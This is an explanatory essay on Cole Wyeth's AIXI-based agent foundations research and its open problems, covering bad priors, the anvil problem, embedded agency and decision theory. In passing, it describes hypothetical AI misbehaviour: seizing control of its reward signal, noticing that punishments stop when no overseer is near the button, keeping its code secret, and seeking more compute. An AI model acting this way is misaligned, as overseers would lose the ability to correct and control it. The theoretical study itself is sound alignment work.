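# Cole Wyeth's open problems in AIXI-based agent foundations

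## What is AIXI, and why does Cole Wyeth want agent foundations built on it?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also noted that its main drawback is that no computer can run it. The theory of AIXI, its variants and the prediction method they are based on is called universal artificial intelligence.

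Agent foundations is the mathematical study of ideal reasoning, decision-making and goal pursuit. Its purpose is to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most researchers in the field know AIXI, and most of them use it as an example of what a theory of agents gets wrong. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, argues that the field should build on AIXI. He began making this case in August 2024 in posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, where he also published a list of open problems.

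### How AIXI works

At each step t, the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. In chess, for example, the actions are moves, the observations are positions, and a win gives a reward of 1.

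If the agent knew how the environment responds to each action, choosing well would be a matter of calculation. AIXI does not know, so it considers every environment that a program can simulate: the program reads the actions so far and produces percepts, possibly with some randomness. To compare programs one needs a common language, and a universal Turing machine supplies it. This is an idealised computer that can run any program whatever, including a simulation of any other computer. Write K(ν) for the length in bits of the shortest description of environment ν on that machine. AIXI starts by giving ν the weight 2^(-K(ν)), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the recipe to Epicurus, who taught that one should discard no hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.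 The weighted sum is the universal environment mixture:

ξ^AI(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ_ν 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(percepts ‖ actions)

The double bar means that the actions are inputs, so the mixture assigns probabilities only to what the environment does, not to what the agent does. Solomonoff's universal distribution ξ_U, which is related but simpler, predicts a sequence of symbols without any actions.

The agent learns by Bayes' rule. Suppose it only observes bits and has only two hypotheses. "Fair coin" has a 3-bit description and "always 1" has a 5-bit description, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or odds of 4 to 1 for the coin. The agent then sees three 1s, which have probability 1/8 under "fair coin" and 1 under "always 1". The weights become 1/64 and 1/32, or odds of 1 to 2. The probability of a fourth 1 is therefore 1/3 · 1/2 + 2/3 · 1, or 5/6. A single 0 would permanently rule out "always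 1".

What remains is the choice of action. Fix discount weights γ_1, γ_2 and so on with a finite sum, and let Γ_t be the sum of those from step t onward. The value of taking action a after history h is then

V(h, a) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_e ξ^AI(e | h, a) · [γ_t · r + Γ_(t+1) · max_b V(hae, b)]

where r is the reward in percept e and b ranges over the actions available at the next step. AIXI takes an action with the highest value. In words, it maximises expected discounted reward under ξ^AI, on the understanding that it will go on choosing well after every possible percept. Exploration needs no separate rule. An action that earns nothing now may reveal which environment is the real one, and the formula credits it with the better choices that follow. It also means that AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to pay.

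Some programs get stuck, running forever without printing anything more. For example, a program that has printed 00 might next print 0 with probability 0.3, print 1 with probability 0.5, and get stuck with probability 0.2. Its probabilities for 000 and 001 then add up to less than its probability for 00. Probabilities that can fall short in this way form a semimeasure, and the missing 0.2 is called semimeasure loss. One cannot simply exclude such programs, because no general procedure can determine which programs will get stuck.

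One can, however, run all programs side by side for longer and longer, and add 2^(-length) to a running total each time one of them reproduces the percepts in question. The total never decreases and approaches the true value, but one never knows how much remains to be added. A quantity that a program can approximate from below in this way is lower semicomputable. The environments in AIXI's mixture are all lower semicomputable, and so is the mixture itself. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such totals, so its approximations can rise or fall. They converge to the true value, though one can't tell how close they are, which makes the ratio limit-computable. Near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit-computable too. Exact AIXI is harder to classify because no finite amount of approximation can establish that two actions have precisely equal value. Its exact place among the uncomputable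 functions is one of Wyeth's open problems.

Cruder approximations of AIXI do run. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### Why MIRI started from AIXI and moved on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, set out its research programme a decade before Wyeth's posts. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could not justify trust in such a system, and that someone should first work out precisely what problem the system is meant to solve. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal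 player that searches the tree of all continuations. No computer could search the whole tree, but people now knew what chess programs were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of the ideal for general intelligence.

Soares and Fallenstein credited AIXI with specifying which worlds are possible, how to weigh them and how to score an agent. But AIXI assumes that the agent sits outside the world and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs, an assumption called Cartesian dualism. A real AI system is a physical process that its environment computes. They therefore posed the problem of "naturalized induction", which is to find the set of possible worlds, and the simplicity weighting over it, for an agent that each of those worlds contains. They also objected to AIXI's use of reward, because an agent that excels at maximising a signal in its observations would probably seize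 control of the signal (wireheading) and neglect whatever the signal was supposed to represent.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen and presses buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and which action she takes is one more fact about it. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but it excludes Emmy by construction. Its guarantees cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so a world containing AIXI is not among the worlds it considers.

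From Emmy's situation they drew four groups of problems:

- how to choose when one's choice is part of the world (decision theory)
- how to model a world larger than oneself
- how to build a more capable successor that keeps one's goals
- how to avoid creating subsystems that work against the whole

In "Embedded Agency", Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant called AIXI "a bit of a foil", though also an inspiration. They felt that they really understood Alexei, their example of an agent outside its environment, and wanted to understand Emmy, who is part of hers, equally well. Most of the field drew inspiration from AIXI but didn't build on its mathematics.

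### The case for staying with AIXI

Wyeth thinks this was premature. He argues that a Bayesian superintelligence has to optimise some utility function using a rich prior, and that any such agent shares AIXI's structure. He infers that analysing agents similar to AIXI is the most direct way to understand real superintelligent systems. He does not say that AIXI is a correct model of them. He compares AIXI to the Riemann integral, which mathematicians replaced with Lebesgue's for many purposes, but only after they understood exactly where it failed.

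In the introduction to his post series, *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth writes that the limitations people attribute to AIXI "should be made rigorous within the paradigm". He expects that many can be repaired there or never arise in practice. Critics usually support their claims about AIXI with informal reasoning. If a claim is true, a proof would show which assumption causes the failure, which is useful to know about any agent for which the assumption holds. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to make rigorous the claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, one that is part of the environment it reasons about.

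This advice on method is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish that a system resembling AIXI is best studied through AIXI. Every Bayesian agent has a prior and a utility function, so the argument from structure supports studying Bayesian agents in general. AIXI is distinguished by a particular prior, unlimited computation and a place outside the world, and critics expect real systems to differ from it on the last two. The comparison with integration doesn't settle much either. Lebesgue's integral agrees with Riemann's wherever Riemann's exists, so the older theorems survived, but nobody yet knows whether a finished theory of embedded agents would agree with AIXI in the same way. The best evidence that it might is that some variants already go beyond AIXI's limits while keeping its framework. For example, a version with reflective oracles can represent agents as powerful as itself.

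Bounded computation is the harder case. Abram Demski has objected that Solomonoff's method leaves out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what a reasoner already knows, such as a digit of π it has not calculated. Wyeth concedes that this is probably true, and treats AIXI as the limit that bounded reasoners approach. In a discussion under his post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he accepts that statements about AIXI will therefore hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all.

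In the same post, Wyeth gives a more practical reason for his preference. Universal artificial intelligence describes an agent as a learned predictor, more or less a black box, plus a search for rewarding actions. He thinks present AI is turning out rather like this, with a pretrained network as the predictor and reward-based training on top. He admits that the match is imperfect, because such training produces habits of behaviour and no explicit planner that anyone could inspect. A commenter added that AIXI's goal is part of its definition, whereas a trained system may end up pursuing something nobody wrote down, and a theory that assumes the goal cannot explain how that happens. Wyeth agreed that there "seems to be a major obstacle here", but suggested that AIXI can at least show something similar, since a bad prior could leave it persistently wrong about what produces its reward.

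By July 2026 there was a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. AIXI Labs (2026), the safety organisation Wyeth helped to found, announced that it believes agents trained by reinforcement over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it added that this claim needs more rigour. A critic replied that one can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but that this is no reason to expect today's training methods to produce one. The critic seems right that the evidence is missing. Wyeth provisionally holds the weaker version, that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to contain the alignment problem. This doesn't depend on convergence and is enough to justify studying AIXI closely, but only the stronger version would justify making AIXI the centre of the field.

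Vanessa Kosoy also starts from AIXI, which she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) as a simplistic model of ideal agency. Her aim, a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is close to Wyeth's. But she treats several of AIXI's features as problems to solve at the outset, including nonrealizability, where the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses, and traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot recover from. When traps exist, finding the best Bayesian policy becomes intractable even for a handful of small deterministic hypotheses, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to learn such a world. Kosoy responded by changing the theory of belief. In her infra-Bayesianism, an agent holds sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and plans for the worst case within them. Wyeth keeps the single universal mixture and studies what it can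 be made to do. He exempts Kosoy's programme from his complaint that the field neglects AIXI, and has said that he does not understand infra-Bayesianism.

### The list of open problems

LessWrong's index page *AIXI* dates "Free Will and Dodging Anvils" to 29 August 2024, "Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations" to 12 September 2024, and "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI" to 7 January 2025. The first post is about whether AIXI would destroy its own hardware (the anvil problem). Wyeth later added a note at the top of the third post, calling its title a drastic overstatement. He now holds that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough.

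Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) is a precedent for Wyeth's list. Wyeth chose problems that bear on alignment or human rationality and sorted them into six groups.

- Computability foundations: how uncomputable are AIXI, its approximations and reflective oracles, exactly?
- Semimeasure theory: which standard tools of probability, such as integration and convergence theorems, survive when probabilities do not add up to one?
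- Algorithmic probability foundations: how does the universal distribution behave in a complex world with some structure, and how much does the choice of universal machine matter?
- AIXI generalizations: what happens to the theory when a general utility function replaces the reward signal?
- Scaffolding the universal distribution: what could a person or other limited agent safely achieve with access to a near-perfect predictor that has no goals of its own?
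- Embedded versions of AIXI: can small modifications make the model work for an agent inside its environment? (Wyeth thought this area too unsettled for a list of exact problems, and proposed experiments.)

The groups depend on one another. For example, one cannot properly define the value of a general utility function under ξ^AI without an account of integration for semimeasures. Wyeth has since marked several of the semimeasure problems as mostly done.

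### The choice of universal machine

One objection applies to AIXI's definition itself, even without considering embedded agents. The definition relies on description lengths, which depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. For pure prediction, the choice is fairly harmless. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two, and changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

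Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy π, for example "do nothing", and any ordinary universal mixture ξ. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first deviates, an outcome they call hell. They then form a new mixture, ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, for some small ε. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so ξ' is as universal as ξ, and some universal machine gives rise to it.

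Let ε be 0.1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and ν keeps about 91 per cent of the belief. Suppose that following π has an expected value of 0.3. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if it is not, so the expected value of departing is at most about 0.09. AIXI therefore stays with π as long as the expected value of π remains above 0.1. This choice is optimal given AIXI's beliefs, but AIXI never learns whether a different action would in fact bring full reward forever.

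In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, some choices of machine make AIXI get only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. On that measure, an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine.

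Requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine would rule out some unnatural machines, but not all of them. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 can run the ordinary machine's programs with 4 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction grows with the length of a description of the policy π, which is short if π is "do nothing". Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to single out a natural one by asking which machines other machines simulate most easily, and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

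Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of forced exploration, which makes its average performance converge to the optimum for any choice of universal Turing machine. But it must take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous to achieve this, and an agent can meet the same standard by falling into a trap and then doing as well as possible there.

Wyeth replies that the result is natural and no obstacle to the theory. He argues that a choice of machine encodes knowledge, because what counts as simple depends on the language, and that no prior is perfectly ignorant. He also considers it reasonable for an agent not to explore when exploring looks too dangerous. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes, so one can correct its misconceptions by supplying a suitable history of interaction as data.

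This last point succeeds against the environment in the proof, because ν assigns probability 0 to any reward above zero after a departure from π, so one recorded case rules out ν. But the designer of a bad machine can postpone hell, so that only departures after the millionth step lead there. This adds only the few bits needed to specify the number, and a record of earlier departures then can't rule out the modified environment. Wyeth's reply replaces the problem of choosing a machine with that of choosing a training history, and whether that is progress depends on how much history is needed.

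The third group on his list includes the question of when a short sequence of observations brings the universal distribution of one universal machine close to that of another. Wyeth speaks of a "curriculum" for AIXI. A good general answer for ξ^AI would turn his reply into a theorem. He also asks whether the universal distribution is an ignorance prior in the sense of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, or the hardest prior to face in some standard statistical estimation problem. Proving either would give the distribution a claim to neutrality that it now lacks.

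The remaining questions in the group concern worlds that are very complex but still have structure. For a deterministic sequence, the classical guarantee is that the number of errors does not exceed the length in bits of the sequence's shortest description. If that length is a billion bits, the guarantee is useless to a predictor that will see only a million. Yet people predict a great deal in a world they could never fully describe. Wyeth asks whether the universal distribution can also do this. He asks whether it predicts "pockets of low complexity" well, such as a video game running on a computer somewhere in a messy environment. He also asks whether it at first favours hypotheses that capture the broad pattern and treat the detail as random, as a traffic forecaster might predict rush hour but treat individual drivers' behaviour as random. He then asks the same questions about ξ^AI, where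 the agent's own actions determine which pockets it sees.

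## Can AIXI learn that it is part of the world?

### The anvil problem

In the anvil problem, a close approximation of AIXI runs on a computer and controls a robot arm that can reach both that computer and an anvil. Critics of AIXI predict that such an agent might drop the anvil on its own hardware just to see what happens.

The prediction depends on the form of AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs that take actions as inputs. Such a program can describe the arm, the anvil and the computer in full detail, and can predict that the camera image will go black. But it can't represent the anvil changing how the agent chooses its next action, because that action comes from outside the program. AIXI therefore gives no weight to the hypothesis that it runs on the computer under the anvil. One can't simply add this hypothesis either, because AIXI is too hard to compute for any environment in its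 mixture to contain AIXI itself.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) argues the point in a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests pointing a scanner at the agent's transistors so that it can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings correctly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, whatever happens to that hardware. Xia then suggests punishing the agent whenever it goes near something dangerous. Bensinger replies that this teaches the agent what its programmers consider dangerous, which doesn't help with hazards they haven't thought of. The agent may also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that triggers them.

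AIXI has something like a concept of death. Wyeth points out in a comment on Bensinger's post that some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, and that such a program could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would expect an anvil to end its percepts. In all its experience, bad spells have ended and percepts have kept coming, and he thinks the simplest programs that fit this history will continue the pattern. Neither calculates the description lengths that would decide the matter. Bensinger says his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a concept of death but eventually arrives at one.

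One commenter described a case in which AIXI might learn that it is part of the world. The agent runs on machines in several cities, and the machines share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. Another commenter replied that the agent would learn only that its cameras and motors in a city work only while a certain building is standing. That may be enough for the agent to avoid anvils.

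Hutter doesn't expect the problem to matter in practice. Wyeth reports that Hutter thinks an agent with a camera will see its own hand moving and model its hardware from what it sees, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the anvil could destroy.

### An agent that thinks its actions do nothing

In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a stranger failure. He imagined an approximate AIXI in an indestructible box, with one wire carrying percepts in and another carrying actions out. The universe outside follows simple laws that the agent can discover. A program that contains those laws needs about 10,000 more bits to specify where the wires are and when to read or set their voltages.

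Two programs then predict the agent's percepts perfectly. The "wired" program simulates the universe and sets the voltage on the output wire to whatever action it receives. The "physics-only" program also simulates the universe but ignores the action, because the simulation already includes the agent's computer, which produces the same voltage. Christiano estimates that the physics-only program is about 10,000 bits shorter, which would give it about 2^10,000 times the weight.

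If the physics-only program is right, all actions have the same value, so it has no influence on the agent's choice. The choice then depends on the remaining programs, and many of these are shorter than the wired program and outweigh it. Christiano's example is a program that ignores the agent's actions unless the agent outputs a particular 19-bit string, in which case it gives a large reward. If this extra rule takes 100 bits to write down, the program still outweighs the wired one by a factor of 2^9,900. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and move on to the next string. Christiano concluded that the agent's behaviour would be more or less arbitrary.

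Wyeth replied years later, in a comment on the same post, that AIXI's simplicity penalty treats actions differently from percepts. A program is given the actions as input, so it has to account only for the percepts. As long as AIXI sees its arm do what it chose, the hypothesis that the arm follows the input perfectly explains the arm's movements, and Wyeth argues that this explanation is simpler than any physical one.

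This doesn't fully answer the argument. Christiano's 10,000 bits specify where in the simulated universe to insert the actions, and a program needs them even if the actions themselves take no bits to specify. Wyeth mentions a different advantage of the wired program elsewhere. Physics-only programs must predict what the agent will do, and no program in the mixture can do this exactly for AIXI. Suppose the agent can see its own choices between two actions, and a physics-only program gives each action a probability of ½. The program then loses one bit of support per choice, and the wired program overtakes it after about 10,000 choices. If the physics-only program instead gives a probability of 99 per cent to the action AIXI chooses, this takes about 690,000 choices.

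The outcome is less certain for a computable approximation of AIXI. Christiano had considered a similar defence and answered that an agent able to watch its own circuits would see what causes its outputs, and that this would remove most of the wired program's advantage.

Wyeth also expects that hypotheses in which actions have no effect will cancel out of the calculation. This is true of programs that ignore actions completely, but programs that reward a secret string cancel only if equally simple programs punish the same string. Christiano agreed that everything might cancel this way but called it "outlandishly unlikely", and neither side has a proof.

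### Recomputing the past

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from experiments on its hardware that its thinking is physical. They eventually found that they had been using different definitions. The formula for AIXI determines what it does only after histories it could have produced itself. Tampering with its circuits produces histories that include an action it would not have chosen, so the formula doesn't determine what AIXI does next.

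Under the natural convention, AIXI takes the recorded actions as given and chooses the best next one. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. You can learn what the buttons do from the friend's moves, but the clumsiness of those moves is not evidence about the game. Likewise, if someone puts electrodes into AIXI's circuits and makes it act badly, AIXI treats the bad actions like the friend's moves and has no way to infer that something in the world caused them.

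In August 2024, Wyeth proposed a different convention, in which the agent disregards its record of actions and works out what it would have done. It computes the action AIXI takes at the start, combines it with the first percept it actually received, computes AIXI's next action from those two, and so on up to the present. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, this gives one sequence of intended actions a* for each sequence of percepts:

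a*_t = π_AIXI(a*_1 e_1 … a*_(t−1) e_(t−1))

The modified agent, π_off, takes action a*_t at step t. It needs about t times as much computation as the unmodified agent, but its near-optimal versions remain limit-computable.

Suppose a robot arm can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 0. On every other step, someone holds a magnet to the circuit that drives the arm, reversing the arm's movement. The camera shows both the arm and the magnet. Ordinary AIXI soon learns that going left gives the higher reward, so it chooses left. When the magnet is present, the arm goes right, and the record shows "right, reward 0". This is consistent with AIXI's existing beliefs, so it chooses left again and receives an average reward of ½ per step.

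The modified agent recomputes its choice as "left" and pairs that action with a percept that shows the magnet, the arm going right and no reward. After some repetitions, its history fits the simple rule that choosing left moves the arm right when the magnet is there. It then chooses right whenever it sees the magnet, the arm goes left, and its average reward approaches 1. Ordinary AIXI would get the same average reward in a video game where a picture of a magnet means that the two buttons are swapped.

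Wyeth's theorem states this equivalence in general. Let f give the probability that the hardware performs action a′ when the agent attempts action a, which may depend on the history. Write f∘π for policy π with its actions corrupted by f. Let μ_f be the environment that receives the attempted action, applies the corruption itself, and then responds as μ would to the action performed. If V(π, μ) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment μ, then

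V(f∘π_off, μ) = V(π_AIXI, μ_f)

The modified agent with corrupted hardware earns the same expected reward in μ as ordinary AIXI with intact hardware would earn in an environment that includes the corruption. This is because the modified agent's attempts depend only on its percepts, so the same percepts lead to the same attempts, and have the same probability, whether we count the corruption as part of the agent or part of the world.

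Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that the modified agent deals with computable corruption optimally. That is true only in the sense in which AIXI itself is optimal. The same equation holds for any deterministic policy, including terrible ones, and AIXI can do badly in μ_f if a bad choice of universal machine gives it a bad prior. The theorem also assumes that f affects only the action performed, and that the agent remembers every percept and recomputes its past choices without error. A magnet near the motor circuit satisfies these assumptions, but an anvil dropped on the agent does not, because it destroys the memory and processor.

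The claim that the modified agent will avoid the anvil is therefore an informal inference. Wyeth imagines that before giving the agent powerful actuators, engineers teach it about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. Because the tampering follows the laws of physics, an agent with a good physical model μ needs few extra bits to describe how its circuits respond, so environments of the form μ_f gain weight. If a magnet disturbs the agent's actions for a second, the same physics suggests that an anvil would disturb them permanently, possibly with zero reward forever, so the agent would consider dropping the anvil a very bad experiment.

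This is plausible, but no convergence theorem supports the last step. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. The agent must judge what the anvil would do without having tried it, so its judgment depends on whether simple physical hypotheses dominate by then.

Xia, a character in Bensinger's 2014 dialogue, proposed much the same training, with a magnet on a fuse. It would have taught ordinary AIXI little, since the record would show the clumsy friend as the cause. Wyeth's change of convention lets the agent learn the lesson. It also weakens one of Bensinger's replies, because the agent now learns about hazards from physics and doesn't depend on its programmers to punish it. Another of his replies still applies, which is that the agent can't learn anything from tampering that erases its memory of the tampering.

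If a hardware upgrade gives an approximate AIXI more computing power, it might recompute its past, find that it had chosen badly, and attribute this to corruption that extra computing power removes. Wyeth suspects that some approximations would seek more computing power for this reason, but has not been able to prove it.

### Pain

Hutter had also argued that dualism does people no harm, since for most of history they believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Commenters on Wyeth's post objected that people also feel pain. One pointed out that people who can't feel it do the equivalent of dropping anvils on themselves, such as poking themselves in the eye for a reaction, jumping off roofs to impress friends, or walking on an injured foot until it turns septic. If humans avoid such harm because they feel pain, their survival doesn't show that a dualist can learn to avoid it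 by reasoning.

Wyeth largely accepts this. He thinks it is wise to include something like pain, such as a lower reward when the agent risks damaging its body, and says that engineers would otherwise have to protect the agent while it learns. When a commenter objected that it would be hard to explain to AIXI what its body is, he answered that nobody needs to, because sensors can send pain signals from the start and the agent can learn later what they mean. But he expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent with the training he describes would avoid damaging itself even without pain sensors.

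The answer about pain sensors works well for ordinary injuries. It is weaker for rare, fatal events, which may give no painful warning. For those, Wyeth still relies on the agent generalising correctly from harmless tampering.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more radical change is to stop treating actions as inputs. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, applies Solomonoff's universal distribution ξ_U to the whole history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, as if one program had produced both the actions and the percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on it:

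ξ^U(e_t | h a_t) = ξ_U(h a_t e_t) / ξ_U(h a_t)

It then plans as AIXI does, with ξ^U in place of ξ^AI. Critics had generally assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody seems to have studied it in detail.

With this change, an agent's choice becomes evidence about the world. Suppose today is equally likely to be a good day or a bad day. On a good day, the reward is 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent goes left with probability 0.9. On a bad day, the reward is always 0, and the agent goes left with probability 0.1. An agent that treats its action as an input expects a reward of ½ from either action. Joint AIXI reasons that if it goes left, today is probably a good day, so it expects 0.9 from left and 0.1 from right. It therefore goes left, even though its action doesn't affect the reward. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Joint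 AIXI also loses the protection that Wyeth invoked against Christiano, because its hypotheses gain weight by predicting its actions.

To test whether joint AIXI can learn, Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple environment. The action is a bit, and the percept is a reward equal to that bit. The program "copy the action" is in AIXI's mixture, so ξ^AI learns this environment whatever actions the agent takes. But for some sequence of actions, the predictions of ξ^U never converge. The probability of the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed amount, and the probability that ξ^U gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks to zero. This follows from a sequence prediction theorem that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011. No program can generate this sequence of actions, so one has to imagine an adversary choosing it.

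Normalisation removes the semimeasure loss in ξ_U by scaling up the probabilities of the possible next symbols until they sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.375 and 0.625. After normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. This includes the copying environment. It follows that without normalisation, joint AIXI in effect keeps assigning the missing probability there to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong reward. Whether a similar result holds for environments with randomness is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

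They assume an adversary because they could find no useful guarantee that joint AIXI learns to predict itself. Its actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can carry out. But in practice the agent chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequence that causes the failure, so the failure doesn't show that joint AIXI behaves badly. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow the actions taken. An agent can predict those perfectly and still be wrong about a better action that it never tries, so the result doesn't show that joint AIXI behaves well. It also gives no bound on how long learning takes.

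Wyeth and Hutter mention a hybrid that may be more promising. It uses the same hypotheses about whole histories, but updates their weights only on how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. The hybrid assigns percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each of ξ^AI and ξ^U gives them, so it would learn the copying environment under any actions. Wyeth and Hutter's preferred solution is the version of AIXI with reflective oracles.

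### Agents whose code others can read

So far, the environment has affected the agent by damaging or disturbing it. Nate Soares of MIRI described games in which nobody touches the agent, but its inner workings matter because someone can observe them. His example is AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on the running time and length of the programs it considers.

In one game, a robot called Rob holds cargo worth $1 and another agent, Omega, holds cargo worth $100. Omega reads Rob's first eight memory registers and trades only if they contain a simple program that commits Rob to handing over its cargo. A small program written for this game wins easily, but AIXItl controls only the register that holds its output. It can't write the required program into the others, so it never gets the $100, however often it plays.

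In another game, both players get 2 points if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that produces heat. Omega protects itself by defecting whenever Rob warms up, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl searches through an enormous number of programs before every move, so it is always hot and gets 1.

Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur in practice. He adds that no code implements AIXI, so there is none to read, although he acknowledges that Soares mostly avoids this error by discussing AIXItl. He also doubts that people would do better. Suppose a doctor will treat you only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. You can't rearrange your neurons; you can at most direct your attention. Wyeth suggests giving AIXI a similar ability. An inner agent would choose an outer agent's computations and observe the results, so thoughts would become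 part of the inner agent's actions and percepts.

If Omega inspects only the outer agent, the inner agent could win the first game by writing the program Omega wants into the outer agent. The second game is harder because the inner agent's own search produces the heat. It would have to hand over control before the game and stay switched off until the end.

The claim that such situations are rare is weaker for software than for people, because a program's developers can inspect its code or run copies of it. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth gives a different reason for setting such objections aside, arguing that embeddedness may matter less if AI improves fairly slowly, through faster software engineering rather than agents rewriting themselves. AIXI Labs nevertheless lists as an open question how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves.

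### Causal and functional decision theory

Newcomb's problem isolates the same issue. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so the theory recommends taking both. People who follow it usually end up with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model of you, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box.

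Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues that a superintelligence with the wrong decision theory could be exploited, for instance by another superintelligence that makes threats. Wyeth, who classes AIXI as a causal decision theorist, answers that a superintelligence could foresee this and either keep its code secret or build a successor with a better decision theory. The second option assumes the agent can reason about replacing itself, which AIXI as defined can't do.

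He also argues that a predictor usually has to simulate the agent, and that an agent unsure whether it is the simulation will take one box for causal reasons. If the chance that it is the simulation is ½, taking one box has an expected benefit of $500,000, because taking one box in the simulation fills the real box. Taking the second box as well adds only $500. But this works only if the simulated agent values the real agent's winnings. AIXI maximizes the expected reward in its own percepts, and the real agent's winnings don't appear in the simulated agent's percepts.

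AIXI has a better defence, at least when the game repeats. It sees what is in the closed box only after choosing, so "the box is full if the agent takes one box" is an ordinary environment in its mixture, and it can learn from experience to take one box. A commenter on *AIXI and Existential Despair* similarly observed that the mixture includes programs in which rewards depend on the agent's decision by indirect logical routes, so the right training might produce an AIXI that handles many such problems. This doesn't help in a game that the agent plays only once, without relevant experience.

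Wyeth replies more generally that functional decision theory has no precise formulation and may never get one. He thinks that if others react to how an agent computes as well as to what it does, designing the agent is an engineering problem that no clean decision theory will solve. An exchange in the comments on Bensinger's earlier post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* gives him some support. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow in each possible universe if its decision procedure gave a certain output. Dai suggested that this already solves the problem of agents that are part of their world. A commenter explained that such an agent would see that much less of the world depends on its decisions after the anvil hits it, and would normally count that as a loss.

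Yudkowsky thought the theory might solve one part of the problem. The theory didn't specify which universes to consider or how to weigh them, or explain how an agent would recognise which processes in a universe are computing its own decision.

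## Can AIXI reason about itself and about agents as powerful as itself?

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI has no hypothesis that describes a copy of itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than the lower semicomputable environments in its mixture. Leike and Hutter (2017) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that no program computes AIXI, for any choice of universal machine.

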